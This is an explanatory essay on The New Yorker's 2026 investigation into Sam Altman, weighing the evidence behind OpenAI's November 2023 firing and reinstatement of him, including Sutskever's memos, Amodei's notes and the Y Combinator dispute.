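# The New Yorker's 2026 account of Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI

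## OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

*Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* is an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. The New Yorker published it online on 6 April 2026 and in its 13 April issue. Much of it concerns five days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then, under pressure from staff and investors, took him back. The directors said publicly that he had been "not consistently candid" with them but gave no examples, which Farrow and Marantz set out to find.

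Farrow spent 18 months on the story, according to Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, a podcast interview from The Verge. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, from the magazine's own radio programme, the host David Remnick said the reporters had spoken to more than a hundred people. Farrow said they had talked to Altman more than a dozen times, counting the final fact-check. They also drew on hundreds of pages of internal records, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*. The best known of these are memos about Altman by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also mentions memos by Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI employee who left to found the rival company Anthropic.

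The article runs to 16,000 words, according to the introduction to a podcast about it, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Marantz told Remnick that it needed the space because he and Farrow had found no single "smoking gun", only a build-up of small, detailed episodes. Readers can't accept or reject such a case as a whole, because each episode has its own documents and witnesses, and some have better ones than others.

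### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders included Altman, Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. In a passage that beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* reproduces, Farrow and Marantz write that the founders thought artificial intelligence might be the most powerful and most dangerous invention in history, and that building it might therefore require an unusual kind of organisation. The founders chose one whose board had to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success.

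In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the subsidiary and earn returns up to a fixed cap, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. By the autumn of 2023 Microsoft owned 49 percent of the subsidiary, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account from November 2023, and a planned sale of shares valued the company at about $86 billion. None of this investment came with a vote on the board. The nonprofit kept full management control of the subsidiary, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of its directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting.

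OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a charitable purpose, whereas the directors of an ordinary company who want to drop a successful chief executive have to consider what shareholders will lose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes that purpose from the nonprofit's founding papers, which say it is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, benefits all of humanity, as opposed to "the private gain of any person". The letter argues that the board owed a special fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of loyalty, to the people the charity exists to serve. The campaign had taken a side in a live dispute, but OpenAI's leaders had used much the same language on this point. Altman had repeatedly said in public that the board could fire him and that this was important.

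The duty did not specify how much damage to the company the directors could accept for the mission, and it did not require them to show that Altman had put anyone in danger. A letter from the consumer group Public Citizen quotes one of the directors who fired him as saying the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". On that reasoning, directors cannot do their job if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, whatever the product is like.

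Six people sat on the board at the start of November 2023. Three of them ran or helped to run OpenAI:

- Altman, the chief executive.
- Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, who was Altman's closest ally there.
- Sutskever, who by Marantz's account had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join what he took to be the more responsible laboratory.

The other three, the independent directors, did not work at the company and held no equity in it:

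- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora.
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), had been a director since November 2018.

The three independent directors made up half of the board, so they needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and only Sutskever's was available. Four votes would not have been enough earlier in 2023, when the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left, and Altman did not fill their seats. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of the nine as loyal to Altman even without Sutskever and regards the failure to replace the three who left as an extraordinary blunder. Sutskever later said in sworn pretrial testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had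 considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam".

OpenAI replaced this structure in a reorganisation completed in October 2025. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) states that the nonprofit remained in control and held a stake of roughly $130 billion in the for-profit company. Farrow, however, told Remnick that OpenAI now functions as a for-profit company in which the nonprofit, once "the main event", has a minority holding.

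### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted on a video call to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* retells this from reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. That evening Sutskever arranged a call with Altman for the next day.

The call took place at about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November. The directors told Microsoft shortly afterwards and gave other investors no notice. OpenAI's own managers learned of the firing from the public announcement, which is still on the company's website (OpenAI, 2023). The board wrote that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence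 in him. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. She had been in OpenAI's leadership for five years and already ran its research, product and safety work. Brockman was to step down as chairman but keep his job. He resigned the same day, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

The announcement contains the sentence "The majority of the board is independent". That had become true only that day, because with Altman and Brockman gone, three of the four remaining directors came from outside the company.

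On Saturday the 18th, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo that ruled out malfeasance (Oreskovic, 2023, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*). He wrote that the firing had nothing to do with the company's finances or safety practices and was "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Because Lightcap had not taken part in the decision, his memo is much better evidence of what management understood on the second day than of the directors' reasons.

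Altman came to the company's offices on Sunday the 19th to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Before the markets opened on Monday the 20th, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. By then about three-quarters of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter that called on the board to resign and threatened to move to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023). Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed. Murati was among them, and so was Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman three days before signing and now wanted him back.

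News of a settlement came on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again the next day. The directors had little to bargain with because they faced losing almost the whole staff, and investors and Microsoft backed Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

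OpenAI's employees call these days "the Blip". Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* traces the name to the Marvel superhero films, in which a villain makes half of the population vanish for five years. The name is a joke among employees who got their chief executive back, and it makes the firing sound like an interruption. Fortune (2024) reported it as staff slang eighteen months before Farrow and Marantz used it in their article.

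### What the public already knew

Very little of this outline was news in April 2026. The harder thing to judge is how much of the explanation was.

In the first days there was hardly any explanation for the firing, so people guessed at the cause. Some blamed a quarrel over the pace of commercial products, and others a secret research breakthrough. By the end of 2023, newspapers had reported that Sutskever went to fellow directors in early October with a list of roughly twenty examples of Altman misleading executives, and that some employees had complained to the board of abusive treatment. The contents of the list were not public at that point.

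In March 2024, the law firm that the new board had hired to investigate the affair concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down but that nothing he had done required his removal. The same month, The New York Times reported that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) reports her reply that the directors had asked for her feedback, that she had told them only what she had already told Altman, and that she had "fought the actions aggressively". In May, Toner said that Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

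Hagey wrote the fullest account before The New Yorker's article, based on dozens of interviews with insiders. The Wall Street Journal published it on 28 March 2025 as an excerpt from her forthcoming book about Altman. She wrote that the trouble began in the summer of 2023, when a director heard by chance that something was odd about the OpenAI Startup Fund. Months later the board learned that Altman personally owned the fund, which held $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of the excerpt. Altman answered that he made no money from the fund and that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons.

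Hagey also reported that Altman had misinformed the board or his own executives about safety reviews of GPT-4, the model then used in ChatGPT, and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati told Toner that after she criticised Altman's management, he brought a human-resources representative to their private meetings for weeks, until she agreed not to share certain information with the board. Altman also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had not said this. thezvi considered this last episode enough to justify the firing, because a chief executive who misreports one director's views to another is trying to choose his own supervisors.

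Sutskever and Murati supplied the documents behind many of these stories. Murati's 2024 denial could still be true, because she could have handed over evidence of bad management and opposed the firing that followed. But the documents make her word "feedback" sound like an understatement.

Hagey also reported that the directors stayed silent because they did not want to expose Murati as a source. Farrow gave Katie Couric a different explanation, that the directors had followed legal advice that some of them now admit was bad. Both could be true, but neither explains why, in Hagey's version, the directors did not tell even Murati their reasons when they asked her to take over.

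Writers agree on most of the events but disagree about what the fight was over. According to a Big Think summary, Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* treats it as an ideological split over whether private capital would corrupt OpenAI's mission. thezvi draws the opposite conclusion from Hagey's evidence and calls the story of a revolt by safety campaigners a falsehood that Altman's allies spread. On that reading, the directors fired Altman for misconduct that would get a chief executive fired at any company. Farrow falls somewhere between the two. He describes the directors as wanting to protect safety and the nonprofit, but most of the evidence he and Marantz gathered concerns Altman's honesty.

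Sworn testimony began to come out in late 2025. Musk had sued OpenAI and its leaders over its turn towards profit, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October. *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) reported excerpts on 2 November. Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also said that, on the weekend after the firing, the board had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

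In the deposition, a lawyer also read Sutskever two sentences from Hagey's article, for which he said he had not been interviewed. He agreed that he had been waiting for the right balance on the board. He rejected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer at Altman's removal, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. His testimony supported the article's account of his conduct but indicated that it had exaggerated his state of mind. Much of the anonymous testimony about November 2023 consists of details about people's states of mind.

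The article came out shortly before the trial in Musk's case, which ended on 18 May 2026 with a jury verdict for OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). Farrow and Marantz therefore wrote without the courtroom evidence, but they could build on Hagey's reporting and the Sutskever transcript. Farrow told Remnick that the memos which got Altman fired had "never been made public". That may be right for the documents as a whole, but some of their lines had been public for five months, because the lawyers had read the opening accusation and several section headings aloud.

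## The private memos and notes about Altman

### How Sutskever put the memos together

Sutskever wrote the memos because the independent directors asked him for evidence. In the deposition, he said he had already told D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley what he thought of Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He no longer remembered the date or exact words of the request. He responded with the 52-page memo, which he described as an effort "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He wanted the directors to know what was in it and thought they should fire Altman.

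Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. The material was largely internal Slack messages and human-resources documents, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. It also included text messages between Altman and Brockman, and pages from Murati's written review of Altman. Sutskever at first could not remember how he got the texts, then said he thought Murati had supplied those too. Before sending the finished memo, he probably showed it to her and nobody else at OpenAI.

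Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a self-deleting email. He said he worried that the memos would leak, but when Musk's lawyer asked what he feared would happen if they did, he cited only "a generalized concern". He gave a more specific reason for not telling Altman, saying that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". As a result, Altman had no chance to answer the allegations before four directors voted to fire him.

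At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). This differs a little from his deposition, in which he described thinking about Altman's removal for a year and writing a memo on request. The accounts could both be true if he had been collecting material before anyone asked for it, but after a year of collecting he would presumably have had more screenshots of his own.

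### Fifty-two pages or seventy

Reports of the article give a different length. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* puts the documents, which it calls "the Ilya Memos", at seventy pages. A second memo is the most likely explanation for the difference. Sutskever testified that he had written a similar document criticising Brockman and sent it to the board as well. The 52-page exhibit that the lawyers showed him was the memo about Altman, whereas International Business Times UK describes the seventy pages as covering both men. The Brockman memo would then be about eighteen pages long, if Farrow and Marantz were counting the same two documents.

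The Brockman memo led to a separate legal fight. Sutskever's lawyers had not handed it over before the deposition, and argued that Musk's side had never asked for it. The magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered Sutskever to produce it by 5 November 2025 unless he won a stay, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. Sutskever had offered to let Musk's lawyers review it under strict confidentiality. On 31 October the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order and wrote that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

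An order of this kind gives a document to the other side's lawyers but doesn't make it public. By April 2026 the public had mostly seen quotations. The court unsealed thousands of pages before the trial, including parts of the depositions of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, according to the newsletter Sources. Farrow and Marantz then quoted more lines from the Altman memo, beyond those that lawyers had read aloud. In *OpenAI #16*, his commentary on the article, the blogger thezvi regretted that readers still could not see the memo itself. Without the full text, nobody outside the case can tell whether a screenshot supports the heading that Sutskever put above it.

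### What Sutskever alleged

Sutskever began with the general charge that Altman lied, undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Tech Brew describes the opening as a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", with "Lying" as the first item. Examples follow under their own headings. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about several of them in the deposition.

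Under one heading, Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the internal panel that reviewed risky models before release. In a section called "Pitting People Against Each Other", he wrote that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who worked on safety and policy. He also described a dispute over her brother Dario, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Asked about them in 2025, Sutskever said his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This complaint accuses Altman of indecision, since a chief executive can set two camps against each other by letting each believe it might win, without lying to either.

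Sutskever made a more serious claim about an episode with Jakub Pachocki, one of the researchers who resigned when the board fired Altman. He wrote that it involved Altman lying, "undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". When Eddy asked what the lie had been, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". This time Sutskever had firsthand knowledge of what Altman had told him. But he did not give Altman's words, and without them it is hard to tell whether Altman lied, changed his plans, or spoke so vaguely that each man heard what he wanted. Eddy then asked whether he had perceived it as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected and threatened to end the questioning, and Sutskever never answered.

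Another section, titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", described Diane Yoon's presence at meetings between Murati and Altman. This seems to be the same episode as Hagey's story of the human-resources representative. Farrow and Marantz add smaller examples, which thezvi quotes. Altman supposedly offered the same job to two people and gave contradictory accounts of who should appear on a live stream.

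Sutskever concluded from incidents like these that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". His judgment was already public before 2026. Fortune (2025) had repeated a line from Karen Hao's reporting in The Atlantic, in which Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

Eddy asked less about what Altman had done than about how Sutskever knew. For four of the allegations in the memo, his answers came out much the same:

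| What Sutskever wrote | How he knew | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out | Murati, citing Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman had misreported Kwon's opinion about the DSB | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman had retaliated against Murati | Murati's screenshots | Yoon |

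Eddy asked why he had spoken to none of the people he named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". On the safety-board passage, he said he had thought at the time that he knew what had happened, but realised in hindsight that he had not. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He thought secondhand knowledge could be useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

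Sutskever's memo suggested that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, among them Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and listed Peter Welinder as a witness. He never discussed following this up with the other directors. He didn't know whether anyone had approached McGrew or Ryder, and to his knowledge nobody had spoken to Welinder about it.

These admissions came under questioning by a lawyer for OpenAI, which wanted the memo to look flimsy. Sutskever still held a stake in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Even so, the admissions are believable, because they mostly embarrass Sutskever. They are also narrower than they sound. He conceded that he had not checked the safety-board allegation, but he did not withdraw it. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the matter, he said no.

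The directors had a firsthand source for some of the memo's claims. In at least four of the episodes, Murati was the person Altman had allegedly lied to, undermined or punished. She could describe those episodes from experience, and the directors did speak to her, but her involvement also made her an interested party. The sourcing is weakest where Murati was repeating what someone else had told her.

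### The Y Combinator claim

One such allegation can be traced most of the way back to its source. Sutskever wrote on the second page of the memo that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors". YC is Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman ran before he joined OpenAI full-time. Sutskever described the behaviours as "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other", and said Altman had therefore managed the firm badly.

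Sutskever got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. The claim had passed through three people before the directors read it, and Sutskever did not say how Lightcap knew.

John Gruber's Daring Fireball post *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He* (2026) reproduces what Farrow and Marantz learned from people at Y Combinator. The two reporters write that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Paul Graham, one of the firm's founders. Graham and Jessica Livingston, his wife and co-founder, had a frank conversation with Altman. Graham then started telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice.

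Y Combinator's public record of Altman's departure is inconsistent. A blog post in May 2019 announced a new president and said that Altman was becoming chairman. A few months later someone edited the post to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, and that phrase later disappeared. A 2021 securities filing still named him as chairman. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he hadn't known about the filing until much later. He has always denied that Y Combinator fired him, and also denies that he resisted leaving.

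Farrow and Marantz attribute this account to several founders and partners of the firm and to documents from the time, which is far better evidence than Sutskever had. The account also supports a somewhat different accusation. Sutskever's list of Altman's behaviours at Y Combinator describes a disorganised and divisive manager but doesn't mention lying, whereas Farrow and Marantz write that the partners mistrusted Altman and that Graham once told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

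Graham objected on X within days, writing that he and Livingston had not removed Altman over the partners' distrust and linking to a statement he had made in 2024. According to that statement, Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told him that if he was going to work there full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else, and he agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote.

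Graham also explained the remark about lying. After Altman had resigned, a partner told Graham that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham replied that Altman had assured him of the opposite, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that every Y Combinator president tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor had also been wrong about it.

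thezvi's view is that Graham misdescribes what Farrow and Marantz wrote and fails to contradict it. On the narrow question of whether anyone fired Altman, that seems right, because they quote Graham himself as saying that he had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply moral pressure. On the motive, though, there is a real contradiction. In the article, the partners' complaints come first and bring about the departure. In Graham's version a conflict between two jobs brings it about, and the complaint he remembers reaches him only after Altman has resigned. The documents that Farrow and Marantz mention could settle the order of events, if they published them.

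Gruber also notes that Graham never says in his replies that Altman is honest. In a later post, Gruber (2026) reports that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 percent of OpenAI, worth more than $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and argues that The New Yorker should have disclosed this when it quoted Graham. The figure comes from a single unnamed contact who knows several of OpenAI's investors. If it is right, Graham has a strong financial reason to protect Altman's reputation in public, and no such reason to say the harsher things people remember him saying in private.

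I would read this differently if Sutskever had known any of it in 2023, but he had only one sentence from Murati about something Lightcap had told her. If the claim is roughly true, he was lucky that his informants were reliable.

### Dario Amodei's notes

The article's other main collection of documents comes from Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI and left in 2020. When the article appeared, Farrow wrote on X that he had obtained more than 200 pages related to a close colleague of Altman's, evidently Amodei. The documents cover a period that ended three years before the firing.

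The most substantial episode concerns Microsoft's 2019 investment. OpenAI's charter contained what employees called the merge-and-assist clause, a promise that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal, in which preserving this clause came first, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was about to close, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which would have made the promise largely worthless. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

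According to the passage thezvi quotes, Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The provision could be checked against the contract, but the denial is harder to establish. If it happened as Amodei describes, lying would have been strange, since the text that disproved the denial was in the room. Altman might instead have lost track of a late change to a complicated contract.

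The second episode took place some months later, when Altman called in Dario and Daniela Amodei and told them he had it "on good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying this. Altman then denied making the claim, saying "I didn't even say that," and Daniela replied, "You just said that." The account of this exchange is secondhand, from a person who had been briefed on it. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he remembered it a little differently and had accused the two only of "political behavior".

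Amodei concluded that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He is hardly a neutral witness, since he runs Anthropic, OpenAI's chief competitor. In early 2026 the two men's feud over military contracts became public, as To Vima reports. The merger that OpenAI's board considered during the Blip could have put Amodei in charge of both companies, according to Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Rivalry between the companies can't have coloured notes from before 2020, because Anthropic did not yet exist. Those notes could still reflect a struggle inside OpenAI, where Amodei had been seeking control of research on terms that Sutskever, no defender of Altman, thought unfair.

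### Do many small incidents add up?

"Neither collection of documents contains a smoking gun," Farrow and Marantz write, and they accept that a reader might shrug at any one incident. Their case rests on the number of incidents. Altman may have forgotten one conversation, changed his mind after another and been misunderstood in a third, but the more such excuses he needs, the less likely it is that they are all true.

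The reasoning is sound if the incidents are independent of each other. Suppose that each incident is twice as likely to occur if Altman habitually deceives people as it is if he doesn't. One such incident should barely change anyone's mind, but twenty independent ones, about as many as newspapers attributed to Sutskever's list in 2023, would together shift the odds by a factor of roughly a million. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a single informant, through a grievance or an honest misreading, would have produced the same list about a truthful man. Then the whole list can't shift the odds by more than a factor of ten, however long it gets. These figures are invented, but there is a similar limit on how much any memo can shift the odds if it draws most of its evidence from one colleague.

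Another problem is how the examples were selected. Sutskever had long wanted Altman gone and was looking for occasions when he had misled people. Anyone who searched several years of a chief executive's messages for that purpose would find some contradictions. Judging Altman requires knowing whether he produced more of them than other people in his position, which a file of bad examples can't show. Graham's reply is interesting partly because it offers a comparison. If every president of Y Combinator wrongly reports that the partners are happy, then the fact that Altman did so is weak evidence about him.

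The article's version of the argument is better than the memo's because it has more witnesses. Amodei's episodes took place years before Murati gave Sutskever her screenshots, and Farrow and Marantz write that Amodei and Sutskever were never close. They also quote a senior executive at Microsoft, which had backed Altman throughout the Blip, as saying that Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". I think the resemblance between the stories counts for more than their number, because people with no common source would be unlikely to invent the same habit. In several of the stories, Altman gives someone an assurance or makes an accusation in private, someone else turns out to have heard otherwise, and when the two versions are compared, he denies his own or can't recall it.

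It is less clear how many of the accounts are independent. The Y Combinator story had spread among OpenAI's senior staff by 2023, and it was included in the memo as though it were another incident in the pattern. Other stories about Altman presumably spread the same way. The more than one hundred interviews are therefore not all independent observations, and because so many of the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell who witnessed events and who is repeating what they heard.

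Two sympathetic readers of the article draw slightly different conclusions from it. thezvi thinks "the result is clear" once the incidents are added up, although he also puts the article in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and would have cut some of it. Gruber finds no firm conclusion in it about whether Altman is generally honest, but considers it unambiguous that Altman is not a man of great integrity.

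Toner testified at the trial that the board had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and had "no one single cause" in mind (Fortune, 2026). The directors could act on such a pattern without proving that any particular statement was a lie. They had to decide whether they could rely on what Altman told them, and a man who tells each person what they want to hear is a poor source of information for a board, even if he means no harm.

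Asking the people involved would have taken little time and could also have made the pattern firmer or smaller. Kwon knew what opinion he had given Altman, and Yoon knew why she had sat in on Murati's meetings. Sutskever said he hadn't thought of asking them, and did not claim that secrecy had stopped him. Secrecy would have been a real obstacle, though. Calling Lightcap to check whether he had said what Murati attributed to him would also have let one of Altman's senior managers know that the board was asking.

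## The magazine's interviews and Altman's answers

Farrow and Marantz questioned many of the people Sutskever had written about, including Altman, which Sutskever had not thought of doing. But Farrow began work about a year after the firing and finished nearly two and a half years after it, so everyone he spoke to already knew how the affair had ended.

### How the reporters handled their sources

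Farrow told Decoder that the true number of sources was "well over a hundred", and that he and Marantz settled for "more than a hundred" because insisting on a higher figure seemed petty. He said sources were very reluctant to be quoted at first, but by the end some were speaking openly and board members were calling Altman a pathological liar. Farrow blamed the long silence on "a lot of cowardice". The national-security whistleblowers he had interviewed in the past risked prosecution, whereas these sources were mostly powerful people with secure careers.

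thezvi quotes a passage from the article in which the investor Josh Kushner, a close ally of Altman, called Murati after she left OpenAI in 2024 and began building her own company. Kushner told her he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues now saw her as an "enemy". Kushner's representative replied that this account did not "convey full context", and Altman said he had been unaware of the call.

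Self-interest could explain why people started to talk, if it had kept them quiet before. OpenAI was the obvious leader in AI when Farrow began, but by April 2026 Anthropic was winning many of the business customers that OpenAI wanted, so criticising Altman had become less risky. That is no reason to disbelieve his critics, but their number could have grown even if his conduct had not got worse.

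Farrow told WNYC Studios that he had received nearly a dozen calls from government officials, investment firms and rivals, who passed on damaging claims about Altman's private life. Intermediaries for Musk, some of them paid by him, were circulating dossiers. Farrow spent months investigating the claims, found no evidence for them, and wrote that rivals were pushing them. Musk declined an interview, though the magazine checked facts with his representatives. Because the reporters were willing to clear Altman of the most lurid accusations, the article is harder to dismiss as the work of his enemies.

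On the podcast Offline, transcribed in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), Marantz said that he and Farrow pressed hardest on stories that might benefit a competitor, and felt confident where the people involved agreed that some version of the event had happened. His example was the "countries plan", an early idea for raising money by playing world powers, including Russia and China, against one another. Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, recalled a discussion that amounted to asking "what if we sold it to Putin?" Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said Brockman wanted a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund the company. Brockman denies that he meant to auction the technology, and OpenAI calls the plan one of many ideas it considered for a time.

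Everyone agrees that these discussions took place, but that settles less than Marantz implies, because the serious accusation is about what Brockman intended. Documents from the time, which Farrow and Marantz also cite, are better evidence of his intentions than either side's memory.

The reporters left some material out. Farrow told Decoder that he had dropped certain episodes after Altman persuaded him that they would be sensational even if true. Answering questions on Hacker News, a discussion site run by Y Combinator, he described an initial closing meeting of nearly eight hours at which the staff debated every sentence, and added that "there is more out there" than the article prints. One reader wrote that this remark had made them search each sentence for hints. That is an unfortunate way to read an investigation, because hints are too vague for Altman to answer or readers to check.

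### Named and unnamed witnesses

The article's best-known judgement of Altman comes from an unnamed board member, who told the reporters, "He's unconstrained by truth." The board member said Altman had two traits "almost never seen in the same person": a strong desire to be liked in any given interaction, and "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the possible consequences of deceiving people. thezvi objects that the two often occur together, because someone who wants everybody to feel good in the moment may not care much whether the pleasant things they say are true.

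Who said this matters because a director who voted to fire Altman would be defending that vote, whereas one who joined afterwards would be describing someone they were still responsible for supervising. The same person told the reporters that the problem was "a practical inability to govern the company". Public Citizen's letter attributes a similar reason to one of the directors who fired him, but the similarity isn't enough to identify the speaker.

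Sue Yoon, a former director who gave her name, was less harsh about Altman than the unnamed director. She is not the Diane Yoon in Sutskever's memo, and she was not on the board in 2023, so she had no vote on the firing to justify. She said that Altman believes the shifting claims in his sales pitches as he makes them, to the point of "fecklessness". Her account describes self-deception rather than lying. Farrow's own view is closer to hers than to the unnamed director's. He told Remnick that he did not come away seeing Altman as a villain, and that Altman often believes what he is saying.

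It is hard to tell eyewitnesses from people repeating a story in the passage where Altman tells Murati that his allies are "going all out" to damage her reputation. Farrow and Marantz attribute this, in the middle of the sentence, to "someone with knowledge of the conversation", and note in brackets that Altman does not recall it. A Hacker News reader asked Farrow whether this confident style meant that the reporters had more corroboration than they could print. It might, but the phrase could describe Murati herself, someone who overheard the conversation, or a friend she told a year later.

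### "I can't change my personality"

The article describes a tense call after the firing in which the board pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he repeatedly said, "This is just so fucked up," and told the directors, "I can't change my personality." thezvi, who quotes the passage, notes that Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it.

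These witnesses heard Altman directly, so the story is better supported than most of Sutskever's memo. But they probably include directors who had just fired him and had reason to remember the remark as an admission.

thezvi takes it as one. "No, I suppose you can't, sir," he comments. On this reading the directors accused Altman of habitual deception and he replied that this was simply how he was.

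Altman's description of himself suggests a more benign explanation. He told the reporters that his troubles came from a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict. Farrow said on Decoder that Altman partly credits this trait for OpenAI's growth, since it helps him unite groups that want different things. If he meant this on the call, he was telling the directors that the behaviour they objected to was inseparable from what made him good at the job.

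Altman may also have meant very little by "I can't change my personality." He had just lost his company and his former colleagues were asking him to confess, so he may have spoken out of exasperation. He could then have been rejecting the charge and complaining that the directors were accusing him of dishonesty because they disliked him.

How to read Altman's answer depends largely on what a director had just said. If he was asked whether he had deceived the board, he was conceding a good deal. If he was asked whether he would behave differently in future, his answer sounds more like despair or refusal. The published passage quotes Altman but only summarizes the board's side, so readers can't tell which question he was answering. On either of the first two readings, though, he was warning the directors not to expect him to change, which would have mattered to a board deciding whether to take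 him back.

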